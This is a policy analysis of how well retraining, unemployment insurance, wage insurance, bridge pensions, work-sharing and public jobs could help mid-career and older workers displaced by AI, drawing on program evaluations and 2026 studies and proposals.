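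Income support should matter most to people in mid-career, who have the most pay to lose. Wandner and his co-authors recommended living allowances for trainees in longer courses. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that vocational programs that paid trainees were more likely to show a significant gain, but the payments had no clear link with the size of the gain. Trade Adjustment Assistance supported people for so long that it may have kept some of them out of work. No one has tested in these programs whether paying trainees would improve a given course, because everyone who took the course got the same terms.

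### Do courses work better when jobs are scarce?

In a slump, trainees have fewer vacancies to apply for and more people competing for them. But employers can be choosier when jobs are scarce, which may make a new qualification worth more. People who study during a slump also give up less pay, because they might not have found work anyway.

Card and colleagues found that programs had larger effects in slumps. Their clearest evidence comes from 200 estimates in Denmark, France, Germany and the United States. In those countries, when annual growth was 3 percentage points lower, a program's effect on employment was about 10 points larger. That difference is more than twice the average effect there and probably too large to take literally. Of the 200 estimates, 147 are German, and the pattern is due in large part to German programs that succeeded in the early 2000s, when growth was slow. Across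 all countries, the link was weaker and only marginally significant. Card and colleagues also caution that the people who enroll, or the programs offered, may change during a slump.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found the opposite. Programs were more likely to produce significant gains when growth was high, and vocational training did worse when unemployment was high. They included only studies that assigned places by lottery, which avoids some of the bias in matching studies. But they compared programs across very different economies, while Card and his co-authors compared programs within the same country. A fast-growing poor country may have better results for reasons other than its growth. An earlier review that they summarize found larger effects during slumps worldwide, but larger effects during booms in Latin America and the Caribbean.

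Timing may explain some of the conflicting findings. Card and colleagues found that training worked best when people enrolled in a downturn and finished in a recovery. Ohio fits that pattern, since college did much more for workers laid off in 2010 and early 2011 than for those laid off just before the Great Recession. Sweden's courses in the slump of the 1990s lasted only about six months, so many trainees probably finished while jobs were still scarce. Hyman found that Trade Adjustment Assistance, with courses of up to two years, did most for workers in counties with high unemployment. A longer course is more likely to outlast a slump, but a 60-year-old who trains for two years may have only a few years left to work afterward.

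## Whether retraining could keep up with displacement by AI

The clearest sign of AI in American employment data so far is a shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records for millions of workers up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

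Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found the same in Denmark. By late 2025, employment at Danish firms that began using AI in 2023 was 11% below its earlier path, relative to other firms. In AI-exposed occupations, the shortfall was 25%. The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect total Danish employment.

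AI may not have caused all of the American gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

A hiring slowdown protects experienced workers only while they keep their jobs. Someone who loses a job at 50 has to find an employer who is still hiring, and the Goldman Sachs analysis suggests that this takes longer if the old job was exposed to AI. According to Lichtenberg, people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

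Goldman's figures cover people who lost exposed jobs, whether or not AI was the cause. The one-year figure is also uncertain, because few people displaced since 2025 had been out of work for a full year by the government's January 2026 survey. Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of the total, but a firm may prefer to blame AI than weak sales.

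Older people in jobs exposed to AI also seem to be leaving work more often than they used to. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) used a monthly government survey to follow Americans aged 55 and over for a year at a time. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers whose jobs scored 18 points higher on a 100-point exposure scale were 0.55 percentage points less likely to stop working within the year. Afterward, that difference shrank by 0.50 percentage points. The clearest increase was in people who were out of work and still looking, while moves into retirement barely changed.

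In Sanzenbacher's model, the change raises a computer programmer's yearly chance of leaving work from 8.7% to 11.1% and an accountant's from 9.9% to 12.1%, but a painter's only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Sanzenbacher uses a lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance and warns that cuts to government research funding may have affected some of the same occupations. An extra two accountants in a hundred leaving each year would be hard to see in payroll totals, so the finding doesn't contradict the ADP study.

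### How much warning workers might get

Much depends on whether displacement speeds up beyond what these figures show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

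METR measured progress in the models, not layoffs, so both could be right. If organizations set the pace, a 48-year-old bookkeeper might have several years to study part-time while still earning a salary, which would avoid most of the forgone earnings. If employers adopt new models as fast as the models improve, the same bookkeeper might choose a two-year course for an occupation that AI starts to take over before the course ends. Employment figures up to mid-2026 look more like the slower path, but they might look much the same early in a fast one, because a firm can shrink for a while by not replacing people who leave.

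### What training has done for people from exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on retraining these workers. Its latest data cover 1.9 million periods of training funded between 2012 and 2024 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) and its predecessor. The researchers compared trainees with similar workers who had received only job-search assistance.

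Trainees from occupations with low exposure to AI gained throughout. For those from highly exposed occupations, the gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to about $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. The researchers attribute this increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more courses in skills that complement AI.

The August 2025 version covers 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023. Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with a jobseeker who had left the system in the same year and came from the same broad occupation group and a similarly exposed job. They also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, schooling, location and several other characteristics. They did not match on past earnings, yet the two groups had earned about the same before the training, which suggests the pairing worked fairly well. But caseworkers decide who may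 train, and they may pick people they expect to succeed for reasons the records don't show.

That version has other limits:

- It included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three quarters after it, so it left out anyone who failed to find work. The estimates barely changed when the researchers relaxed this rule.
- Only 22% of the training records had complete occupation codes, because local boards decide whether to report them. The final sample had 108,215 periods of training.
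- The follow-up ended three quarters after people left the program, too soon to show whether the gains lasted.

Most of the gain also came in the years when worker shortages were worst, so it might shrink in a weaker job market. The gain is also very large. At $3,000 a quarter, it comes to $12,000 a year, more than 25% of the roughly $40,000 a year that trainees had earned before. In the Workforce Investment Act lottery, by contrast, access to training money produced no detectable gain, though many people in the control group trained anyway.

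The trainees are also unlike many of the people whom AI might displace next. Common jobs among the most exposed trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, which pay much less than accounting or programming. In the 2025 version, trainees from exposed occupations gained an average of $1,470 a quarter, but those who aimed for another AI-heavy occupation gained 29% less. But in 25% to 40% of occupations, people who left for more exposed jobs ended up better paid. Paralegals and others from legal occupations ranked highest on this measure.

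The main results are split by exposure, not by age, but *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) does report outcomes by age, from 23 million WIOA records. Jacobs and Canedy scored each person on the change in their pay and the change in how routine their work was, weighted equally, and counted a score above zero as a success.

| Age | Share with a positive outcome | Share of records with enough data to score |
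|---|---|---|
| 35 to 39 | 59% | 1.0% |
| 45 to 49 | 55% | 0.9% |
| 50 to 54 | 53% | 0.8% |
| 55 to 59 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 60 to 64 | 47% | 0.5% |

The decline with age is steady, but it is weak evidence about training. Only about 5% of the people in these records trained, and the rest received lighter help such as counselling. There is no comparison group, so the table may only reflect how displaced workers of each age fare with or without help. Jacobs and Canedy think the table understates the disadvantage of age, because the score leaves out people who didn't find work. Those who trained had a median age of 30, against 39 for those who didn't, so there are few older trainees to study.

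Jacobs and Canedy found that WIOA rarely moved people into work that is harder to automate, which seems to conflict with the findings of Hyman and colleagues. About 45% of participants returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. But these figures cover all participants. Among trainees, 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work, compared with 22% of the others. Jacobs and Canedy also measured routine work, such as data entry, rather than exposure to AI. A clerk who becomes a marketing analyst has moved to less routine work, but perhaps to work that is more exposed to AI.

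### If the new skill doesn't last

The earlier example of a course that costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year assumed that the gain would last until retirement. The gain may not last that long if AI keeps spreading into new occupations. The table repeats the calculation, again with a 2% discount rate, for skills that lose all their value after a certain number of years.

| Years the skill keeps its value | Value today of the extra pay | Result after the $10,000 cost | Yearly gain needed to break even |
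|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5,800 | −$4,200 | $3,470 |
| 5 | $9,400 | −$600 | $2,120 |
| 10 | $18,000 | +$8,000 | $1,110 |
| 15 | $25,700 | +$15,700 | $780 |

The course breaks even if the skills it teaches last about 5.3 years. A 50-year-old with 15 working years left who had to retrain every five years would take three courses and lose about $1,600 in total. If the skills lasted three years, the worker would take five courses, lose almost $19,000, and be better off taking a lower-paid job that needs no course.

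Younger workers would also lose much of their advantage in training if skills became obsolete quickly. If a skill lasts only five years, the course is an equally bad investment at 30 and at 50, and age matters only for people within five years of retiring.

A cheaper course does not necessarily repay its cost sooner, because repayment also depends on how much the course raises earnings. A $3,000 course that adds $500 to $750 a year takes between four and six and a half years to repay. Reducing the wages people lose while they study would help more than cutting course prices. Suppose someone who earned $40,000 a year uses a $2,500 voucher for a six-month course and gives up $20,000 in wages. If the course adds $12,000 a year, as Hyman and colleagues' latest estimate implies, it repays the full cost in just under two years, so even a skill that stays useful for only a few years is worth learning.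 If the true gain is a quarter of that, repayment takes about eight years. The case for repeated retraining therefore depends heavily on whether that estimate is right.

Skills from past retraining have often stayed useful for more than five years, though not always until retirement. The gain from Trade Adjustment Assistance had almost disappeared by the tenth year, while the gain from college courses in Washington State had not faded after ten years. People took those courses before generative AI existed, and the evaluations did not measure what a second course does for someone whose new occupation has also disappeared.

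A second job loss would probably reduce a worker's pay less than the first, because people who have been in a job only a short time lose a smaller share of their pay when they lose it. But a worker who has to start again every few years never builds up the long service that used to bring higher pay.

### How many people could train

Many workers exposed to AI will keep their jobs or easily find others, so exposure alone doesn't show how many people will need a new occupation. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to separate these groups. They scored each occupation on how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs, based on the workers' savings net of debts, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, the number of jobs near where they live, and the share aged 55 or over.

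Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tended to have a greater capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million highly exposed workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were in the bottom quarter for capacity. That count comes from the January 2026 working paper, which covers 356 occupations. The version in a University of Chicago Press book covers 300 occupations and gives a count of 3.3 million. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists the book chapter as the paper's published version, so Manning and Aguirre probably now stand by the smaller number. Exposure and capacity are both averages for whole occupations, so a 61-year-old lawyer with no savings counts as well placed because most lawyers are.

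The next table shows how many of these vulnerable workers would be displaced in a year at three invented rates of job loss.

| Share losing their jobs in a year | Out of 3.3 million | Out of 6.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 165,000 | 305,000 |
| 10% | 330,000 | 610,000 |
| 20% | 660,000 | 1,220,000 |

According to Jacobs and Canedy, WIOA provides around 200,000 training vouchers a year at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. The actual number may be lower, since the training records in their study and in Hyman and colleagues' both work out to about 140,000 a year. Most of the vouchers also go to people who have not lost a steady job. If they are divided between WIOA's two adult programs in the same way as the training in Jacobs and Canedy's records, only about 60,000 a year go to displaced workers, or one for every 18 Americans who lose a long-held job in a typical recent year, before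 any surge in job losses from AI.

Fewer people would want a training place than the table suggests. In Washington State, 11% of displaced men aged 35 and over took a college course. Trade Adjustment Assistance got about a quarter of eligible workers into training. If a quarter of 610,000 displaced clerks trained, they would need about 150,000 places a year. The whole WIOA system provides roughly that many now, so its capacity would have to about double. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, adds that people near retirement may not be interested, and that families without savings may find it too risky to give up paid work even when the course is free.

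Teaching 150,000 more people at WorkAdvance's highest cost of $6,700 a person would come to about $1 billion a year, which is small by federal standards. The government spends $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, which help lower-income students pay for college. The 2025 budget law opened these grants to job courses of 8 to 15 weeks from July 2026. A grant for a short course can cover the teaching but not a mid-career worker's lost pay. Replacing some of that pay would cost much more. If half of the 610,000 displaced clerks drew support on the scale of Trade Adjustment Assistance, at about $27,000 each, the bill would be over $8 billion a year.

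A government can also expand training faster than it can find good courses or employers who want the graduates. Sweden's mass training in the slump of the 1990s did not make trainees more likely to find work. American jobseekers with a training voucher already choose among more than 75,000 programs without comparable data on how well each one works. The sector programs with the best results relied on screening applicants and on staff who knew local employers, and both are hard to expand quickly.

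### Whether there would be jobs to train for

If AI reduces the number of good jobs, training may only change who gets the ones that remain. Jacobs makes this point about sector programs, whose strong results show that their graduates got better jobs but not that the number of good jobs grew. Most trials don't detect when trainees take jobs that other jobseekers would have gotten. If those jobseekers are in the control group, the measured effect is even larger, although no more people are working.

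In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether helping some jobseekers find work makes it harder for others to find it. They studied a French program for young, educated jobseekers. A lottery among 235 local job markets decided whether the program would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible people in each. A second lottery picked the individuals. The researchers could then compare people who got no help in markets where many others did with people in markets where nobody did.

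After eight months, eligible jobseekers who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. The advantage was temporary, and part of it came at the expense of those without an offer. This crowding out was worst in weak job markets and where the jobseekers competed mainly with other educated people. The program had very little net benefit.

The French program offered job-search help to young people, so the result may not carry over to training for older workers. Training can create a job if the graduate fills a vacancy the employer could not otherwise fill, as may happen in nursing. Studies of Sweden's mass training found no clear sign that it crowded out ordinary jobs. But many displaced workers seeking the same few kinds of work in a weak job market would face conditions closer to those in which crowding out was worst in France. The large recent gains for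 American trainees came when employers were short of staff.

Older trainees would also be applying for beginners' jobs, which employers have cut back in exposed occupations. Both the ADP study and the Danish one found that firms had adjusted by employing fewer people, not by changing wages, so a 50-year-old who compares salaries before choosing a course would get little warning that an occupation had almost stopped hiring newcomers.

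Work that is less exposed to AI can also be physically demanding, which is a drawback for older people. The five least exposed jobs on the scale Sanzenbacher used are two mining jobs, hospital orderly, spray painter and fiberglass laminator, all of which involve handling machinery, materials or patients. Among Jacobs and Canedy's trainees, the most common new job was truck driver, at 16%, followed by registered nurse and practical nurse. Sanzenbacher found that older workers in physical jobs such as painting still stop working sooner than accountants and programmers, even after the recent rise in exits from exposed jobs. A 57-year-old clerk who retrains as an orderly may be safer from AI but have fewer years to earn back the cost of the course.

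## Other policies proposed for workers displaced by AI

Retraining does little for someone with few working years left, or with no suitable job to train for. A government could instead replace part of the lost pay, support older workers until they can retire, or try to keep jobs from disappearing. American think tanks and AI companies proposed all of these in 2026, often several in one package.

### Three American packages

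In May, the think tank Third Way published *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), which proposes that the federal government guarantee a minimum unemployment benefit in every state, let more people qualify, and pay it for longer when layoffs spike. The plan would add wage insurance for displaced workers over a certain age, and an apprenticeship university in each state to set up courses with employers. To pay for this, Horwitz and Moller would tax capital gains and dividends more like wages, which they estimate would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also tax investment gains that now escape tax when the owner dies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that one way of doing so would raise more than $200 billion over ten years.

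Together the two taxes would raise about $60 billion a year, roughly seven times what it would cost to support half of 610,000 displaced clerks as generously as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did. But Horwitz and Moller don't say what the new benefits would cost, at what age workers would qualify for wage insurance or how much of their lost pay it would cover.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into types rather than proposing a single plan. "Brakes" slow the automation of jobs, and "steers" push employers and workers toward choices that leave people less vulnerable. "Buffers" include unemployment pay and training, and "shifts" are deeper changes such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth. Brookings warns that training alone doesn't readily produce good jobs.

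In November, Equitable Growth released *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, on the premise that uncertainty about the pace of AI job losses does not justify inaction. Equitable Growth's March study of TAA had already called for help that arrives quickly and lets workers choose their own way forward. It also called for better data on where displacement is happening, and for help to particular places even if the losses are spread across the country.

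The proposals differ on whether help should depend on AI having caused the job loss. Third Way's wage insurance would cover pay cuts due to AI disruption. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" for workers displaced by AI, combining longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead aims to reduce the harm of losing a job for any reason, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening unemployment insurance rather than creating new programs.

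Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) delayed help by requiring proof that trade had caused a job loss, which is a reason to help displaced workers whatever the cause. Job losses from AI would be harder to trace than those from imports, because a firm can buy new software and lose customers in the same year. Covering every cause would cost more, however, since about 1.1 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for at least three years, so far mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

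### Replacing lost income

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's old wage while they look for a new job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that most states pay it for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12 weeks. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, while reformers have proposed national rates closer to 50% or 75%.

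A benefit that replaced 50% of wages would pay someone who had earned $50,000 a year about $5,800 over 12 weeks or $12,500 over 26. At 75%, 26 weeks would pay $18,750. Another 13 weeks at the 50% rate would cost $6,250 per person, or about $3.1 billion for every 500,000 people who used all 13 weeks. Even the largest of these payments is less than a tenth of the $220,000 that Jacobson and his co-authors estimated a typical long-tenured displaced worker loses by retirement.

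Longer unemployment benefits can also help workers find better jobs. According to Equitable Growth, after North Carolina cut the amount and duration of benefits in 2013, workers there found jobs that suited them less well and paid less. A study of California's records from 2000 to 2020 found little support for the usual objection that generous benefits keep people from working. These findings cover workers of all ages. The closest evidence for workers over 50 is the weak result for older TAA participants, who received extended unemployment pay, though some had probably planned to retire anyway.

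Higher benefits also don't help people who never apply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied, some because the rules confused them. Self-employed people usually can't qualify, so a 58-year-old accountant who starts working for herself after a layoff loses that protection. Congress covered such workers temporarily in 2020. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* describes a permanent alternative, a modest weekly "jobseeker's allowance" for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for regular unemployment benefits.

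The existing federal program for extending unemployment benefits might not start in time. It adds 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment, but its triggers have worked so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. AI could also displace many workers in one occupation while barely raising the overall unemployment rate. If 610,000 clerks lost their jobs in a year and none found work, the national rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. Horwitz and Moller propose a trigger based on layoffs, which would come closer to detecting such losses but would still miss firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

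Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings, 2026) proposes a new form of insurance against AI disruption. Litan had argued for wage insurance a decade earlier. The American wage insurance program cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker. At that cost, covering all 1.1 million people who lose a long-held job each year would take about $3.4 billion a year, before any savings on benefits or added tax revenue. The figure could be higher if more people knew about the new program than about the old one. Wage insurance has the best evidence of any income policy for workers around 50. The main worry about a larger version is that employers would lower their wage offers.

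*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. But just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to be members.

### A bridge to retirement

A government can support workers close to retirement until their pension starts, instead of retraining them. Under Germany's 2020 coal phase-out law, workers at coal power stations and lignite mines who lose their jobs at 58 or older can draw a monthly payment for up to five years, until they can claim a pension. The government set aside close to €5 billion for these payments.

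A bridge payment of $2,000 a month for five years would cost $120,000 per person, more than four times what TAA spent on each worker. Some of that money would go to people who would have found a job anyway. Among Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a long-held job, 57% were working again in January 2026. Others might stop looking for work because of the payment, as some laid-off Americans seem to do when the disability rules loosen at 50.

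Germany was able to limit the cost because its government was closing the plants and knew who worked in them. An AI version would need another way to decide who qualifies. Opening it to everyone who loses a job at 58 would include people with good job prospects, and restricting it to AI layoffs would bring back TAA's problem of proving why workers lost their jobs. A government could instead offer the payment only after a year of failed job search, though some people would then search less hard as the date approached.

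### Keeping and creating jobs

Under work-sharing, a firm with too little work cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Suppose a firm has 100 employees on $1,000 a week and its work falls by a fifth. It could lay off 20 people, who would each draw $500 a week at a 50% benefit rate. Or it could move everyone to a four-day week, with the government paying each person half of the missing $200. Either way the government spends $10,000 a week, but with work-sharing nobody loses their job. Older staff gain most, since the fall in pay after a layoff grows with years of service.

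German employers relied heavily on subsidized work-sharing, or *Kurzarbeit*, in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, when factories lost orders that later came back. If software permanently takes over a fifth of a firm's work, the subsidy only postpones layoffs unless the firm finds other work for its people. A permanently shorter week would avoid this problem by spreading the remaining work among more people. Brookings notes that several advanced economies have run four-day-week trials for over a decade, but that hardly anyone connects the results to AI.

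The government could also hire displaced workers directly. Edwards (2026) suggests letting workers choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with jobs in an expanded AmeriCorps (the national service program) and work such as the census. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* mentions job guarantees that provide temporary public employment, and adds that it is still unclear which industries workers should retrain for. At $15 an hour, 100,000 full-time jobs would cost about $3.1 billion a year in wages alone.

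In Orfao and Malo's meta-analysis, public job schemes lowered older people's chances of finding other work. That matters if the public job is meant to lead to a private one, but much less if there are few private jobs to find, because the worker at least has a wage and something to do.

Edwards thinks the main obstacle to any long-term program for the unemployed is health insurance. Americans who lose a job often lose their employer's coverage, and to keep it they must pay the employer's share as well as their own. Private plans charge people in their fifties and early sixties more than younger adults, and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, starts at 65. Unlike a cash benefit, a public job with insurance would solve this problem.

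Some states have tried to stop employers from replacing people in certain jobs. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would protect media workers and truck drivers, among others, or make employers assess the effect on jobs before they bring in new technology. New York legislators have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers, or to deny those companies subsidies. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* argues for keeping people in care work in particular.

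These measures cost the government little, and firms and their customers pay instead. A slower pace could help older workers more than younger ones, since a 57-year-old needs only eight more years in the job to reach 65. Nobody has measured whether they work, and employment data give reason for doubt. Firms that use AI have mostly cut back on hiring, which a tax on layoffs wouldn't prevent. If dismissing people became expensive, employers might also become more reluctant to hire a 55-year-old who had already lost a job elsewhere. Bill Gates's "robot tax" would avoid part of this problem because it taxes the machine instead of the layoff, and the revenue could pay for retraining. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose changing the tax code so that it no longer favors investing in equipment over employing people.

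### New money and new rights for training

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched RAISE US in June 2026 with a $500 million fund to help workers through the transition to AI, according to Fortune's *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026). RAISE US's partners include Bank of America and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Raimondo opposes both slowing AI development and a universal basic income, and wants the country to overhaul how it trains workers and moves them between jobs.

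The RAISE US fund is about as large as one year of federal spending on training vouchers. At $6,700 a person, WorkAdvance's highest cost, it could train about 75,000 people once. It could do more good by testing approaches nobody has tested, such as a sector program only for displaced workers over 50, with places assigned by lottery. The fund is too new to have results.

New Jersey legislators have introduced several bills for a "right to retraining". Members of Congress proposed a federal version before the pandemic, but it is not advancing. TAA gives an idea of what such a right might achieve. It entitled every certified worker to help, but only about a quarter trained. A legal right also wouldn't remove the limits on how fast good training can expand.

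Apprenticeships deal better with the cost of studying in mid-career because apprentices earn a wage while they learn. Brookings reports that apprenticeships receive a small fraction of the public subsidy that goes to higher education. Third Way's plan does not specifically address whether firms would take on a displaced 55-year-old as an apprentice. One option is to subsidize wages more for older recruits, as Singapore does.

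### The argument that past help failed

In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that earlier efforts of this kind "have done little to benefit those making the transition" and have raised the cost to society. Gramm is a former Republican senator, and Solon is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. They think a country gains most from new technology when workers and capital move quickly to better uses, and that a larger safety net could leave millions idle.

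Mathematica's evaluation of TAA and the lottery for Workforce Investment Act vouchers both support Solon and Gramm, but their claim is too broad. Hyman found large, though imprecisely measured, gains from TAA. Wage insurance got workers of about 50 back into a job sooner, which is what Solon and Gramm want, and seems to have paid for itself. The lasting losses in Pennsylvania also showed that workers without help don't move to new jobs as smoothly as Solon and Gramm assume. The evidence is a good reason to avoid long programs that pay people while they stay out of work, but it doesn't justify offering no help at all.

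### Matching the policy to the kind of job loss

Several proposals try to plan for more than one possible future. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as summarized in Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, varies its policies with the unemployment rate. At around 5%, Anthropic suggests wage insurance, training grants, tax incentives for keeping staff, and investment accounts that would give people a stake in AI companies. At 10%, it would add longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically. If unemployment rose above any past peak, it would look for new ways to redistribute income. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who modeled several long-run scenarios for the US economy and federal debt, think policies that would work across many of them are especially valuable.

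The table sorts the policies by the kind of loss rather than by the unemployment rate. That rate is a rough guide for older workers, because a 57-year-old can lose an occupation for good while the rate stays at 5%.

| Policy | One job loss, other work available | Repeated job losses | Lasting fall in demand for labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | Pays for a better search | Helps only people who have worked long enough to requalify | Runs out |
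| Wage insurance | Good fit, especially around 50 | Pays less each time if it starts from the last wage | Little use without vacancies |
| Retraining | Worthwhile with enough working years left | Worthwhile only if the course is cheap or the skill lasts | Mostly changes who gets the jobs |
| Early pension | Suits people close to retirement | Suits people close to retirement | Leaves out everyone younger |
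| Work-sharing | Suits a temporary drop in work | Postpones the next layoff | Could spread the remaining work, if made permanent |
| Public jobs | A last resort | Gives steady work between private jobs | Good fit, at a high cost |
| Slower automation | Gives time to retrain or retire | Makes losses less frequent | Delays the fall |

Most wage insurance bases payments on the drop in pay from the last job, so it pays too little to workers who lose jobs repeatedly. If a worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 and, a few years later, to $32,000, a scheme that covers half of each drop pays $5,000 a year after the first loss and $4,000 after the second. By then the worker earns $18,000 less than at the start. Basing the payment on the best-paid job of the past ten years would fix this, but it would cost more.

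If demand for labor fell for good, insurance would make little sense, because it is meant for people who will find work again. Marinescu would then replace it with an income guarantee and put less emphasis on getting people into jobs. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that no new kind of program is needed, since most Americans already have no job at any given time and pensions, unemployment benefits and public health care exist to support them. A 66-year-old who never works again does have Social Security and Medicare, but a 52-year-old would wait ten years for even a reduced Social Security pension and thirteen for Medicare. An investment account opened for them this year would also have little time to grow.
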